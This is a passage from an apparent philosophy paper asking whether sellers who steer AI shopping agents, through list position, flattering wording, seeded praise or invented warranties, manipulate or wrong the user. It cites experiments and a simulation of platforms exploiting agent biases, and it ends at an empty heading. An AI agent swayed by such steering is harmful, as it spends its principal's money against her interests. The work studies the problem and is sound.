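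Another is what the agent's designers intended. They presumably didn't want it to pay a large premium for the word "keep". But many of a model's habits emerge from training without anyone choosing them. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row of a page to the top, and probably no one intended either preference. Designers may also have aims that conflict with Ana's. If a marketplace built its own agent to favour paid listings, and the agent chose B for its paid position, it would be working as intended.

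The best of the three standards is what a competent chooser, acting for Ana, would do with the same facts. "Competent" can't mean "average", because order and wording influence people too. The standard refers to facts rather than claims because a competent shopper who would buy A knowing the facts might well buy B if they believed in the invented warranty.

This standard is easiest to apply when only the presentation changes, because we don't have to decide how much sound quality is worth. Suppose the agent picks A when both cards use the same wording, but picks B when B's wording is flattering. The facts are the same in both cases, so one of the choices is wrong unless the two products are equally good value. A is just as good as B and $13 cheaper, so the mistake is choosing B.

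| Case | Ana's instructions | Designers' intentions | Competent chooser with the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | No fault | Probably a fault | Fault, unless position is good evidence of quality |
| Frame | No fault | Probably a fault | Fault |
| Prior | No fault | Unclear | Fault if the agent should have discounted the praise |
| Facts | No fault | No fault | Probably no fault |
| Lie | No fault in the purchase | Fault | Fault |

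In the Facts case, the agent knows more about B than about A. A cautious buyer might pay a little extra for quality she can confirm, so choosing B isn't clearly a mistake. A very diligent agent would look for a test of A first, but the seller didn't discourage this agent from looking, so the complaint is about the agent's effort.

In the Order case, the agent might wrongly infer that B is at the top because it is better, which would make the case close to ordinary deception. Or it might hold no false belief but give the first product too much attention. Allouah and colleagues found that agents kept most of their preference for the top of the page after being told to ignore position. This suggests a habit of attention more than a considered inference, since the agents could have dropped an inference once told to ignore position.

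Cohen gives an example in which the order of true statements misleads someone. A man wants his colleague to be angry with Y. He describes a blunder, knowing that the colleague will immediately suspect Y, and only a few sentences later reveals that Z was responsible. By then the colleague is furious, and learning the truth doesn't fully calm him down. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, relevant information also came too late, but for a different reason. Agents often accepted the first offer before a better one arrived.

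In the Frame case the agent needn't believe anything false, and it may even be able to work out that the two cards state the same rate. Its mistake is giving one wording more weight than the other. On the trickery account, this can count as a fault even without a false belief. It is less certain that B's seller acted manipulatively. He controls only his own card, and might have written "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" because it is true and sounds friendly. If he chose it because he knew that agents would overvalue it next to A's card, he meets even Noggle's standard.

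### Telling only the helpful truths

In the Prior case B's maker says nothing false, so any trickery must be in what the maker leaves out. Suppose the maker praises B's sound and never mentions complaints about its ear pads, which wear out as quickly as A's. On Noggle's account, deliberately withholding a fact that one considers relevant is manipulative. His example is a charity that collects money for a good cause without mentioning that much of the money pays for overheads, including large salaries. But if every such omission is manipulative, so is much ordinary advertising.

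Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023) offers a narrower test. Breakey calls it "rational manipulation" when someone argues sincerely for a conclusion but holds back a true fact for fear it would mislead the listener, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. For example, a supporter of abortion rights might avoid mentioning facts about fetal development that she thinks would wrongly change her listener's mind. People expect salespeople to present one side, so a salesman who does so usually isn't guilty of rational manipulation.

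Breakey's concept also excludes framing and putting some facts ahead of others, since nobody has time to say everything, but it does cover burying a fact in the fine print to suppress it. The concept therefore doesn't apply to the Order and Frame cases, though he stresses that conduct outside it may still be wrong. The concept also requires sincerity, so it doesn't cover B's maker if the maker doesn't believe that B is the better product, but this insincerity makes the selective praise worse.

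Cohen (2023) gives expectations a similar role in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, which distinguishes deceiving people from keeping them in the dark. Withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. But an influencer can manipulate people without deceiving them. Cohen imagines a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, although the company hasn't told them anything false. Repeated praise might similarly give a model an inflated opinion of B without any false statements.

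How much an agent should discount the praise depends on where it appears. On the maker's own website, a competent reader would expect one-sidedness and allow for it. If the maker pays people to post the same praise on forums without disclosing the payment, readers have no such warning. Training adds another problem, because a model may absorb the praise but lose track of who wrote it. If the maker published under its own name, this loss alone doesn't mean it tricked the model. But a maker who spreads praise hoping that models will lose track of the source is exploiting a fault, and the trickery account rightly treats that maker differently.

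### Nagging, guilt and an agent's patience

Some manipulation looks more like pressure than trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. He isn't convinced that he should take it, but he agrees in order to stay on good terms with her. She hasn't deceived him, and refusing would be awkward and difficult for him but not overwhelmingly hard.

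In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, against his own judgement of what is best. Giving in is then a mistake, so pressure and trickery both lead the target into a mistake. One of Klenk's examples makes this doubtful. Taylor hates drinking, but he drinks to keep a cheap room in a fraternity house in an expensive city. If he thinks the room is worth it, he is acting on his best judgement, and it is hard to see what his mistake is.

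Pressure of this kind doesn't work well on agents. Nagging works because it is unpleasant and giving in makes it stop, and guilt works on people who care what others think of them. A shopping agent isn't known to feel discomfort, and it has no friendships to protect. Even the usual commercial form of pressure, a warning that stock is running out, had very little effect in the audit.

A closer counterpart is to make it harder for the agent to keep looking. A marketplace could hide A's details behind several extra pages, which Wadi and Ma's experiment suggests might work, or a seller's software could repeat its offer until the buyer's agent ran out of time. But an agent that stops searching because each page takes time may be choosing sensibly, just as Taylor may be. To act akratically, an agent would have to do something like write a comparison that favours A and then order B anyway.

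### When Ana forms no belief

If Ana approves the purchase because she trusts her agent's recommendation, the report route applies, and tricking the agent tricks her too. But if the agent buys B without asking her, she forms no belief about B. She may still have a false belief that her agent chooses on the merits, but she believed that before the seller did anything. He didn't cause the belief; at most, he made it false on this occasion. When a thief takes a car from a garage, the owner's belief that the car is there also becomes false, but nobody would say the thief had tricked the owner. Cohen cites the philosopher James Edwin Mahon for the view that preventing someone from acquiring a true belief keeps her ignorant but doesn't deceive her. This describes Ana's position well. Barnhill's requirement that the lapse typically be against the target's self-interest doesn't change the result,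 because the lapse would still have to be Ana's.

Noggle's definition complicates this case because it treats manipulation as an attempt, and an attempt can fail. If B's seller expects customers to read and trust their agents' recommendations, he is trying to mislead those customers, including any who never look. On this view, he could act manipulatively towards a customer who never reads the recommendation without succeeding in manipulating her. If he expects only software to respond, he isn't trying to mislead any customer. The lack of an attempt to mislead a person also matters when courts have to decide whether someone can deceive a computer.

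In the Lie case, the seller may still deceive Ana directly, long after the agent spent her money. If B breaks after six months and she reads the listing to see what the seller promised, she may believe the warranty claim for the first time.

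## Manipulation as harm or disregard for interests

When an agent buys without asking, steering it can cost Ana $13 without changing her beliefs or interfering with her reasoning. Under a harm-based test, steering an agent manipulates its principal only if it leaves her worse off. The test suits delegation, because people can be worse off without noticing. It also avoids the question of whether a language model reasons, since only the result for Ana matters. But "worse off" is a comparison, so the test gives no answer until someone specifies what to compare her purchase with.

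### Worse off than what?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses harm as one possible element in a definition of manipulation. It cites the view that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. For a shopping agent, the baseline for this comparison could be no influence, a random order of products or the best choice available.

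These baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a third pair of headphones, C, costs $160 and would suit Ana as well as A or B. Her agent always buys whichever pair is listed first, and the marketplace was going to list C first. B's seller then pays for the top position, and the agent buys B for $143.

- Without the payment, the agent would have bought C, so Ana saves $17.
- With the three pairs in random order, she would have paid $144.33 on average, so she saves about $1.33.
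- The best choice was A for $130, so she loses $13.

The comparison with no influence is the most natural, but it makes the answer depend on facts unrelated to the seller's conduct. If the marketplace would otherwise have listed A first, the same payment would have cost Ana $13, and B's seller may not know which product he displaced.

A random order is a baseline that treats all sellers alike and suits a setting where some product has to come first. But it is too lenient, because a useful ranking is much better than chance and could get a lot worse before a random one would serve shoppers better. Using the best available choice as the baseline is too strict. It makes the seller responsible for the agent's own bad habits, and in a shop with hundreds of listings, hardly any purchase is the best possible.

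Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem in measuring how AI systems change people. If the baseline is how the person was at the start, every change looks harmful, even when a news service has only kept her informed. Some researchers try instead to estimate how she would have changed without the system. The equivalent for Ana's agent would be its choice in a marketplace that nobody had tried to influence, but that marketplace would still have to list its products in some order.

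The choice of baseline can even reverse the conclusion about a whole market. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated six sellers, a platform that ranks their products and a shopping agent that picks one. The simulation used no live language models, and the agent was a formula with biases based on published tests of real ones. Consumer benefit was measured as the product's quality minus its price. It averaged 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and the sellers used no tricks, but 0.191 when the platform and the sellers both learned by trial and error what earned them most.

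Two other baselines follow from the qualities and prices in the model. The table compares the exploited market, at 0.191, with all three.

| Baseline | Consumer's average benefit | Exploited market by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | About 0.14 | About 40% better |
| Ranking by quality | 0.303 | 37% worse |
| Always the best product | 0.41 | 53% worse |

Affonso treats the ranking by quality as the fair baseline, which seems right if shoppers can reasonably expect that. But then whether a ranking counts as harmful under this test depends largely on an earlier judgement about which rankings are fair.

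### Steering that helps or changes nothing

Steering also benefited consumers in one case in Affonso's simulation. When the sellers learned but the platform kept ranking by quality, consumers' benefit rose by 9.6%. Sellers of better products earned more on each sale, so they could spend more on descriptions that appealed to the agent, and its bias toward such descriptions led it to better products. The harm test implies that the sellers manipulated none of the consumers who gained, even though they used keyword tricks and framing.

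That may be acceptable for a flattering description, but it is much less acceptable for a lie. Suppose Ana's agent is about to buy B, and a consumer group publishes a false safety warning about B so that agents will buy A. Ana saves $13, so by the harm test the group hasn't manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who disagree about whether nudges manipulate don't settle the matter by pointing out that the nudges help.

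A defender of the test could count lost autonomy as a harm, and Susser and colleagues consider it a deeper harm of online manipulation than any financial loss. But applying the test would then require knowing whether the influence had undermined Ana's autonomy, which is the question that accounts based on bypassing reason were already meant to answer.

Steering can also leave the principal's outcome unchanged. Suppose B costs $120, less than A, and the agent would have bought it anyway, but B's seller invents a warranty to make sure. Ana gets the same headphones at the same price. This arguably made no difference to her, but the seller did the same thing as in the Lie case and was only lucky that the lie was unnecessary. Under the harm test, this could count as a failed attempt at manipulation, but that description is awkward if the agent believed the lie and chose B because of it.

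If both pairs cost $130, Ana loses nothing when the other seller pays for first place, but A's seller loses a sale. A test that covers only harm to the principal misses the one party who is worse off.

### Two cents, a million times

Suppose that a seller's payment for first place makes agents choose a phone cable that costs two cents more than an identical one. Over a million purchases, buyers lose $20,000, but none of them loses enough to care. If the harm test excludes trivial losses, the seller hasn't manipulated anyone, but if it includes them, he has manipulated a million people, which sounds exaggerated when each lost only two cents.

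Adding up the losses seems the obvious solution, and they can be added by buyer or by seller. If Ana's agent makes 500 such purchases a year from 500 different sellers, she loses $10, although no seller took more than two cents from her. Each seller may also have made thousands of dollars from other buyers. A test that examines one purchase at a time misses both totals.

Agents make this pattern more likely. Affonso points out that a sales trick works on some shoppers and fails on others because people have different weaknesses, whereas an AI agent responds to the same input in much the same way across millions of purchases. It also makes sense for Ana not to check, because a minute of her time is worth more than two cents. It is therefore better to ask how the seller's practice tends to affect people.

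### Influence that typically works against someone

Anne Barnhill's definition is close to this, adding a condition to the trickery account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, the ways in which the target falls short must be "typically not in her self-interest", or likely not to be in her self-interest in the present context. Because the condition is about what is typical or likely, influence can still count as manipulation when it happens to benefit the target. The seller of the two-cent cable also meets the condition, since his method makes buyers pay more for nothing.

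Whether an influence typically helps or hurts people depends on which cases it is compared with. In Affonso's simulation, allowing sellers to learn raised consumers' benefit by 7 to 9% as long as the platform gave quality at least a third of the weight in its ranking. When the ranking depended entirely on sellers' bids, allowing sellers to learn cut consumers' benefit by 69%. Polishing a listing and bidding for position may therefore typically help buyers in one marketplace and hurt them in another. Barnhill's phrase about the present context allows for this, but the seller may not know how the marketplace calculates its ranking.

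Klenk argues that manipulation needn't be against anyone's interests. In one of his examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment learns that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk considers this manipulation, even though the voters reason well and the result may suit them. The example is not decisive, because many people would call her insincere but not manipulative if she keeps her promises. The seller in the Facts case similarly offers good evidence because he wants a sale.

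One of Barnhill's examples, which Klenk discusses, is harder to assess. Janice plans a trip to New York. Her father keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she eventually feels so guilty that she cancels. It is unclear that cancelling harmed her, so someone could deny that he manipulated her. But Barnhill's condition can cover the case even if Janice would have hated the trip, because guilt of this kind probably tends to work against people's interests.

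Delegation creates a different difficulty, because Barnhill assumes that the person who falls short is also the person whose interests matter. Ana's agent falls short when it overvalues the word "keep", but as far as anyone knows it has no interest of its own in which headphones it buys. The condition can apply to the agent only if "self-interest" means Ana's interest. That reading is sensible because the agent is supposed to choose for her, but meeting the condition then shows only that the seller manipulated the agent at her expense.

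### Benefit to the influencer

Instead of looking for a loss to the target, one can look for a gain to the influencer. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, do this in a definition meant for AI systems that talk to people. An AI system's communication is manipulative on their definition if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of these reasons:

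- it bypassed her rational deliberation;
- she adopted a faulty mental state;
- she was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost on her for refusing.

Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't require the person to lose anything or the system to intend anything. It does require the behavior to help the system meet its training objective, which separates manipulation from error. Designers whose system says something misleading that doesn't serve its objective have a different problem from designers whose objective rewards misleading people. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers may not be able to identify the source of the problem from the objective alone, since a model can also learn manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet.

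In Ana's case the AI is the target, so the seller takes the role of the influencer and the agent takes the role of the person. The Order case then fits quite well. The agent registers B's position and gives it too much weight, and B's seller gets the sale.

But B's seller gets the sale in all five cases, so the benefit doesn't distinguish them. The benefit requirement matters mainly when the influencer gains nothing. The consumer group with its false safety warning, or a prankster who got agents to buy ugly headphones, would be manipulating someone only if achieving their aims counts as a benefit. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may also be too broad, because it covers jokes and stories with unexpected twists. They prefer a wide definition because they want developers to notice such behaviour even when it is harmless.

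### Not caring whether the method reveals reasons

Klenk's view concerns whether the influencer cares if his method reveals reasons to the target, not losses or gains. Klenk first called this lack of concern "carelessness" but renamed it "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because many manipulators plan with great care.

This kind of indifference differs from not caring about the target. Parents may care deeply about a child's reasons for going to bed and still use whatever method works. Klenk counts them as manipulators, though he thinks their manipulation is often permissible. A marketer whose poster describes a medicine's real benefits needn't care about the aims of everyone who reads it. He doesn't manipulate them, because he chose a method that shows them their reasons.

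Klenk suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen another method if this one hadn't revealed reasons. His verdict on the Facts case therefore depends on why the seller published the report. Klenk can accept that result because he treats manipulation as morally neutral.

### Which of Ana's interests count?

Any account based on harm or interests needs a view of what is good for the principal. Kenton and colleagues mention several candidates from earlier work by Iason Gabriel, including a person's instructions, her informed preferences and her well-being. These largely coincide for a request like "good headphones", but they can differ.

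Suppose Ana tells her agent to buy the cheapest wireless headphones. If she thought about it, she would rather pay more for a pair she could repair, because she hates throwing things away. She also has early hearing loss, so a pair with a volume limit would be best for her health. She knows this and, after careful thought, still doesn't want a limit. The cheapest pair follows her instruction, the repairable pair fits her considered preferences, and the pair with the limit is best for her welfare.

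If the maker of the volume-limited pair pays for first place and the agent buys that pair, Ana is better off by the welfare standard and worse off by the other two. The welfare standard would let a seller override a decision she had thought through and call the result a benefit. The instruction standard would protect her from that, but it would count help from the maker of the repairable pair as a setback, and it gives little guidance when she asks only for "good headphones".

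Considered preferences seem the best general standard, because the agent is there to carry out Ana's aims. A clear instruction should still bind the agent, partly because it is usually the best evidence of what she wants and partly because she is entitled to decide without explaining herself. However, outsiders have to guess what Ana would want on reflection, whereas they can read her instructions. A seller who claims to know her considered preferences has an obvious motive to guess in his own favour.

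### When nobody means to manipulate

A seller who invents a warranty deceives deliberately, but much steering comes from people or software with no plan to deceive. Marcia Baron, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulation requires only "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how, but he needn't be aware that he has this aim.

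Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this is plausibly why she gives them, though she doesn't consciously intend to cause guilt. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious plan can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, but that seems to excuse her because she doesn't know her own motives.

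The question is sharper for algorithms, which may have no intention at all, conscious or otherwise. In Affonso's simulation, for example, a platform sets how much weight its ranking gives to sellers' bids in each round, and it also controls badges and decoy products. It learns by keeping a running estimate of what each combination earns, mostly repeating the best one and occasionally trying another. The sellers learn in the same way how much to bid and how aggressively to write their descriptions.

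The agent's formula adds 0.40 to a product's score for first place and another 0.90 for being in the top three. A product in first place is therefore about 3.7 times (e^1.30) as likely to sell as the same product in fourth place. The platform never sees this formula and finds only that it earns more when it gives bids more weight. It earns more because high bidders then get the positions where products are more likely to sell.

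Consumers' benefit fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned and rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned. When both learned together, it fell by 37.1%, more than the 17.4% loss that would result from adding the two effects. Sellers of poor products could use bids to buy the positions where the agent was easiest to influence, and the worst product's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. Even when consumers overrode half of the agent's recommendations, they were 15.1% worse off.

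Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. It is vertical because the platform and the sellers occupy different levels of the market, and tacit because they make no agreement. Neither has to understand the bias they both exploit. When Affonso replaced the agent with one that judged only quality and price, the extra loss from learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. The size of the losses is less informative, because Affonso assumed that position matters far more to the agent than quality or price. But the simulation shows that ordinary profit-seeking can produce the Order case without anyone planning it.

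Whether such a marketplace manipulates shoppers depends on one's view of intent. If manipulation requires a conscious plan, no one is manipulating the shoppers, though they lose as much as if someone were. The encyclopedia reports two compromises. On one, such software manipulates only in a looser sense, and on the other, its influence is only "manipulation-like". Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to define intent for software, one of which requires a system to foresee the results of its actions. Affonso's platform hardly meets that condition, since it records what worked but has no model of why.

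On Baron's view, the focus is on the company, whose managers want agents to buy and may be reckless if they let software choose the ranking without checking why it works. The charge of recklessness was weaker before researchers showed that agents favour certain positions in a ranking. Managers who now avoid asking why revenue has risen are like Joan, who might have discovered her motive if she had looked.

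Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) offers a way to define manipulation without requiring intention. In its example, an Instagram algorithm meant to suggest interesting videos learns to show extremist propaganda and gun advertisements because viewers can't look away, though the engineer never intended this. But dropping intention altogether would count too much as manipulation. A man who has recently stopped drinking might see a stranger who looks like his former partner and feel a sudden urge to get drunk, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

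Under the proposed solution, a feature manipulates only if it tends to influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making and is there partly because of that tendency. The stranger's face doesn't meet the second condition, but the algorithm's choice of videos does, because the algorithm picks videos for their effect on viewers.

If the same test applies to an agent's decision-making, it works well for rankings. Software that puts B first because agents overvalue first place is manipulating them. An alphabetical list that happens to put B first may be just as bad for Ana, but the agent's bias isn't the reason B is first. Klenk's indifference test is worse at telling manipulative rankings from harmless ones. Suppose the software learns that putting the best products first brings customers back, and ranks by quality for that reason. It is still indifferent to revealing reasons, so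 on Klenk's view it seems to manipulate the agent by giving it a good list. The Cardiff test avoids this because a ranking by quality doesn't work by bypassing the agent's decision-making.

Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. On this view, someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever the source of the influence intended. Othello would have the same complaint if Iago were a machine. Ana could therefore be a victim even if there is no manipulator. But this reverses the usual order of questions, because we have to know whether the ranking treats her unjustly before we can say that it manipulated her.

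### How the five cases come out

The table applies the accounts to the original cases and treats Ana's considered preferences as her interests. For Barnhill and for Kenton and colleagues, it uses the adapted versions, in which the agent makes the mistake and the relevant interests are Ana's.

| Case | Ana is worse off than without the move | Typically against a principal's interests (Barnhill) | Benefits the seller through a fault in the agent (Kenton and colleagues) | Seller is indifferent to revealing reasons (Klenk) |
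|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Yes | Depends on how the marketplace ranks | Yes | Yes |
| Frame | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, if he chose the wording only because it sells |
| Prior | Yes | Probably | If the agent should have discounted the praise | Probably |
| Facts | Yes | No | Probably not | Not if he published it to inform |
| Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The harm test excludes none of the cases, so treating harm as necessary for manipulation causes no problem here, but it doesn't help distinguish the cases either. If harm were enough to make influence manipulative, the honest seller in the Facts case would be a manipulator. Measuring harm against a different baseline wouldn't separate him from the liar, because both get the agent to buy B instead of A.

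Barnhill's condition gives the most useful results. Complete and accurate test reports usually help buyers, even though this one cost Ana money, while invented warranties usually hurt them. In the Order case, the result depends on whether paid positions tend to go to good products. In the Prior case, praise that leaves out a product's faults tends to make agents overpay, though less if rival makers praise their own products just as selectively.

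These verdicts concern the agent. If Ana approves the purchase because she trusts a distorted recommendation, Barnhill's condition can apply to her directly. If she never looks at the recommendation, only the harm test applies to her unchanged, and it gives the same result for the honest seller and the liar.

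## Whether the person served is wronged

A seller who steers Ana's agent could wrong her without manipulating her, just as a courier would if he stole her headphones. Wronging her means giving her in particular a complaint against him, and she may have one even if no account of manipulation applies to her. A loss alone does not give her a complaint, since the honest seller in the Facts case costs her $13 and she has nothing to reproach him with.

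Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, which seems justified. A common view is that manipulation is wrong by default, but that weightier reasons can justify it and some settings, such as games and drama, remove the objection. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of it makes social life easier, for instance by calming someone's insecurities. That argument does little to justify a seller steering software, because software isn't known to have insecurities.

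### What the loss explains

If manipulation is wrong because it harms its target, delegation changes little, since Ana can lose money without noticing. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any people defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target. More plausibly, harm makes an existing wrong worse.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives welfare a different role. Manipulation replaces a person's choice about their own life, which they probably know best, with the choice of an outsider who probably lacks important information. This applies less directly to Ana, who has already left the choice to her agent. Still, the agent has her request and may remember that she wears glasses, while B's seller knows nothing about her. When he pays for first place, the decision depends less on what the agent knows about her. That is a good reason to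 discourage steering in general, but it doesn't explain what Ana can complain about when B happens to suit her best.

### Autonomy and a choice already handed over

The philosopher Greenspan describes two reasons to value autonomy. It helps people get other things they want, and respecting it is part of respecting them as people who can set and pursue their own ends. If steering an AI agent reduces the autonomy of the person it serves, that person has a complaint on both grounds.

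Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with the wrong of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two of her objections. One is that manipulation doesn't stop the target from choosing, and usually depends on the target making her own choice. The other is that an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily reject manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Buss's main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through manipulation.

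Defenders of autonomy can answer the first objection by saying that being autonomous takes more than being able to choose. Someone with false beliefs may reason well from her own values and still be less able to achieve the goals she has chosen. They can answer the second by saying that manipulation isn't wrongful if an autonomous person would accept it.

If Ana approves the purchase, Buss's first objection applies to her as it would to anyone. If the agent buys without asking, the seller doesn't depend on her choice, but he doesn't take it from her either, because she had already delegated that choice to the agent. The reply about ends fits Ana better than it fits most victims of manipulation, because her agent exists to help her achieve her ends, and steering it makes it worse at this without changing anything in her mind. Buss's second objection is much weaker here, since two people who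 flirt may both enjoy it, but Ana gets no pleasure when a seller charms her software.

However, many other events make Ana less able to achieve her ends, such as a price rise or another shopper buying the last pair of A. These don't violate her autonomy, so defenders of the autonomy view still need to explain which kinds of interference do.

Some interference also supports a person's autonomous decisions. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems right to do it, though it would have been better to find another way. A defender of autonomy can explain this by saying that Irving briefly reduced Tonya's autonomy to protect it later. That explanation doesn't work for an agent that buys without asking. Suppose Ana has resolved to spend less, and a friend plants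 a false warning that stops her agent from buying expensive speakers. Ana might still resent the trick, even though it didn't make her own thinking less autonomous, even briefly, and it helped her keep her resolution.

### Whose reasoning the seller uses

A Kantian explanation is that manipulation wrongs people by treating them as things. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators are interested in reasons only as "causal levers", so a bad reason can serve them as well as a good one. But using people is often harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of waiters, who use their customers. The explanation therefore has to identify a kind of use that wrongs people.

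Renzo (2025), as quoted in the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, argues that a manipulator takes over the victim's practical agency, which is her capacity to decide what to do in response to reasons. The capacity still works, but it serves the manipulator's ends. Renzo thinks this also explains what is wrong with manipulating people for their own good. Someone who manipulates a friend into achieving the friend's own goal still imposes an end on her, because he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

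This fits Ana's case well if she approves the purchase. She reasons that her agent has compared the products and recommends B, so she sensibly decides to buy it, and the seller earns $143. It also explains how the consumer group might wrong her with its false safety warning even while saving her money.

If the agent buys without asking, only the agent deliberates, and it is less clear whose practical agency the seller uses. It could be the agent's own. But if software has a kind of agency that others can misuse, the complaint would belong to the software, and Ana's would remain unexplained. A more promising answer looks to what she did earlier:

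1. When Ana arranges for an agent to act for her, she exercises her practical agency.
2. The seller's plan works only because she made this arrangement.
3. Therefore, the seller uses her practical agency for his own ends.

The conclusion doesn't follow. On Renzo's view, a manipulator exploits the way his victim responds to reasons. A burglar's plan may work only because a family decided to go on holiday, but he benefits from their decision without using their capacity to decide. B's seller likewise had no part in Ana's decision to delegate.

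Someone other than the seller might have misled Ana into delegating. Suppose a marketplace tells shoppers that its agent always finds the best deal, while it sells the positions that the agent favours. The marketplace then gets Ana to delegate by giving her a misleading reason, and her reasoning serves the marketplace's ends. Renzo's explanation can therefore apply to purchases that Ana never sees, but the wrongdoer is then whoever misled her into delegating, which will often not be the seller.

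### Fair terms

Greenspan's own explanation depends much less on what goes on in the victim's mind. She argues that objectionable manipulation sets up unfair terms of social exchange, because the manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over the other person's choice situation. She compares this to price-fixing. The comparison suits delegation, because a cartel can deny customers a fair deal even if they have never heard of it and have made no mistake in their reasoning.

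Greenspan also considers power that people give up voluntarily. In her example, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't respond to the sirens, and the crew takes the opportunity to mutiny. They violate his autonomy even though he chose to depend on them. Ana's agent isn't disloyal, so a closer parallel would be an outsider who tampers with the ship's compass while Ulysses is tied up. The outsider also exploits a power that Ulysses handed over for a particular purpose.

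Which terms are fair depends on the relationship. Greenspan sees nothing wrong with dropping hints or steering a conversation towards a favourite topic, as long as the other person can easily recognise and resist these moves. Using an item's position in a list to influence an agent fails that test, because agents can't easily ignore position, even when told to.

But Ana's complaint also depends on what the marketplace has told its customers. A marketplace that promises to rank by quality and then sells first place breaks its own terms, but her complaint is much weaker if it says clearly that positions are for sale and the developers of agents can allow for this. Ana and B's seller have hardly any relationship before the sale, but any buyer can expect a seller not to lie about his product. Greenspan's explanation therefore implies that the Lie case is wrong, and that whether the Order case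 is wrong depends on disclosure. The explanation is harder to apply to the Frame case, because there is no accepted standard for how flattering a true sentence may be.

### Whether the wrong is always the breach of another right

The philosopher Sophie Gibert rejects most of these explanations. According to her abstract, reprinted in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), when manipulation is wrong, the reason has to do with people's rights against interference, not with what it does to the target's reasoning. She calls this the Reductive View because it reduces the wrong to the infringement of some other right.

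One of Gibert's examples resembles the Order case. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that their high prices make him willing to pay more for sweaters and ties. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, reports that Gibert doesn't think this is wrong even by default. If she is right, a seller who pays to be listed first wrongs Ana only if he infringes a right of hers that isn't specifically about manipulation.

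Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells Tom truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that this is ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have and so can too easily invent one whenever the account needs it. A fair test of a proposed right is whether people would recognise it in situations that involve no manipulation.

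Ana's property right in her money passes easily, because it explains what is wrong with theft. It also covers the Lie case if fraud invalidates her consent to the payment. In the Order and Frame cases, however, her agent had authority to spend the money, and she received the headphones it paid for. Anyone who argues that the paid position made her consent defective would have to explain why the saleswoman's suits don't do the same to her customer's consent, and that explanation would probably appeal to manipulation again.

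A right not to be deceived passes too, since people resent being lied to even when the lie wasn't meant to influence what they did. But if Ana never looks at the purchase, she has no false belief about B, so the right would have to cover lies to those who act for her. This extension is reasonable, because if a seller lied about a warranty to Ben, her human assistant, most people would think that both of them could complain. Even the extended right doesn't cover the Order and Frame cases, where the seller tells no lie.

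That leaves a right against interference with someone, or something, that acts for her. Suppose a shopkeeper uses a sausage to lure a blind man's guide dog into leading him past the shop. The shopkeeper damages nothing and tells no lies, and the dog isn't a person with a complaint of its own about the route. But the owner clearly has a complaint, and it doesn't depend on what he believed or how far he had to walk. The right also explains why someone who locks Ben in a storeroom until a sale ends wrongs Ana as well as Ben. The right seems to exist independently of manipulation.

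The limits of this right are less clear. Giving Ben a test report also affects how he does his job, and nobody needs Ana's permission for that. So the right can forbid only influence that diverts a delegate from the task, and to apply it we need some idea of how a competent delegate would choose. The right is broader than a right against manipulation, since it also covers the locked storeroom and the bag of ice on the thermostat. This answers Parmer's possible objection that the two rights are the same.

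If Gibert's saleswoman may show Ana the suits first, it would be strange if she wronged Ana by doing the same to Ben, Ana's delegate. Delegating shouldn't give Ana more or less protection than she would have in person. A sensible rule is to judge an influence on her delegate as we would judge an influence of the same kind and strength on Ana. Strength matters because a flattering phrase might influence an AI agent far more than it would influence Ana.

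Parmer also says that Gibert needs to explain why people complain about manipulation so often if it is never what wrongs them. This is less of a problem in Ana's case. She would naturally complain that somebody interfered with her agent, which is already a complaint about the kind of right Gibert has in mind.

### Wrongs without loss

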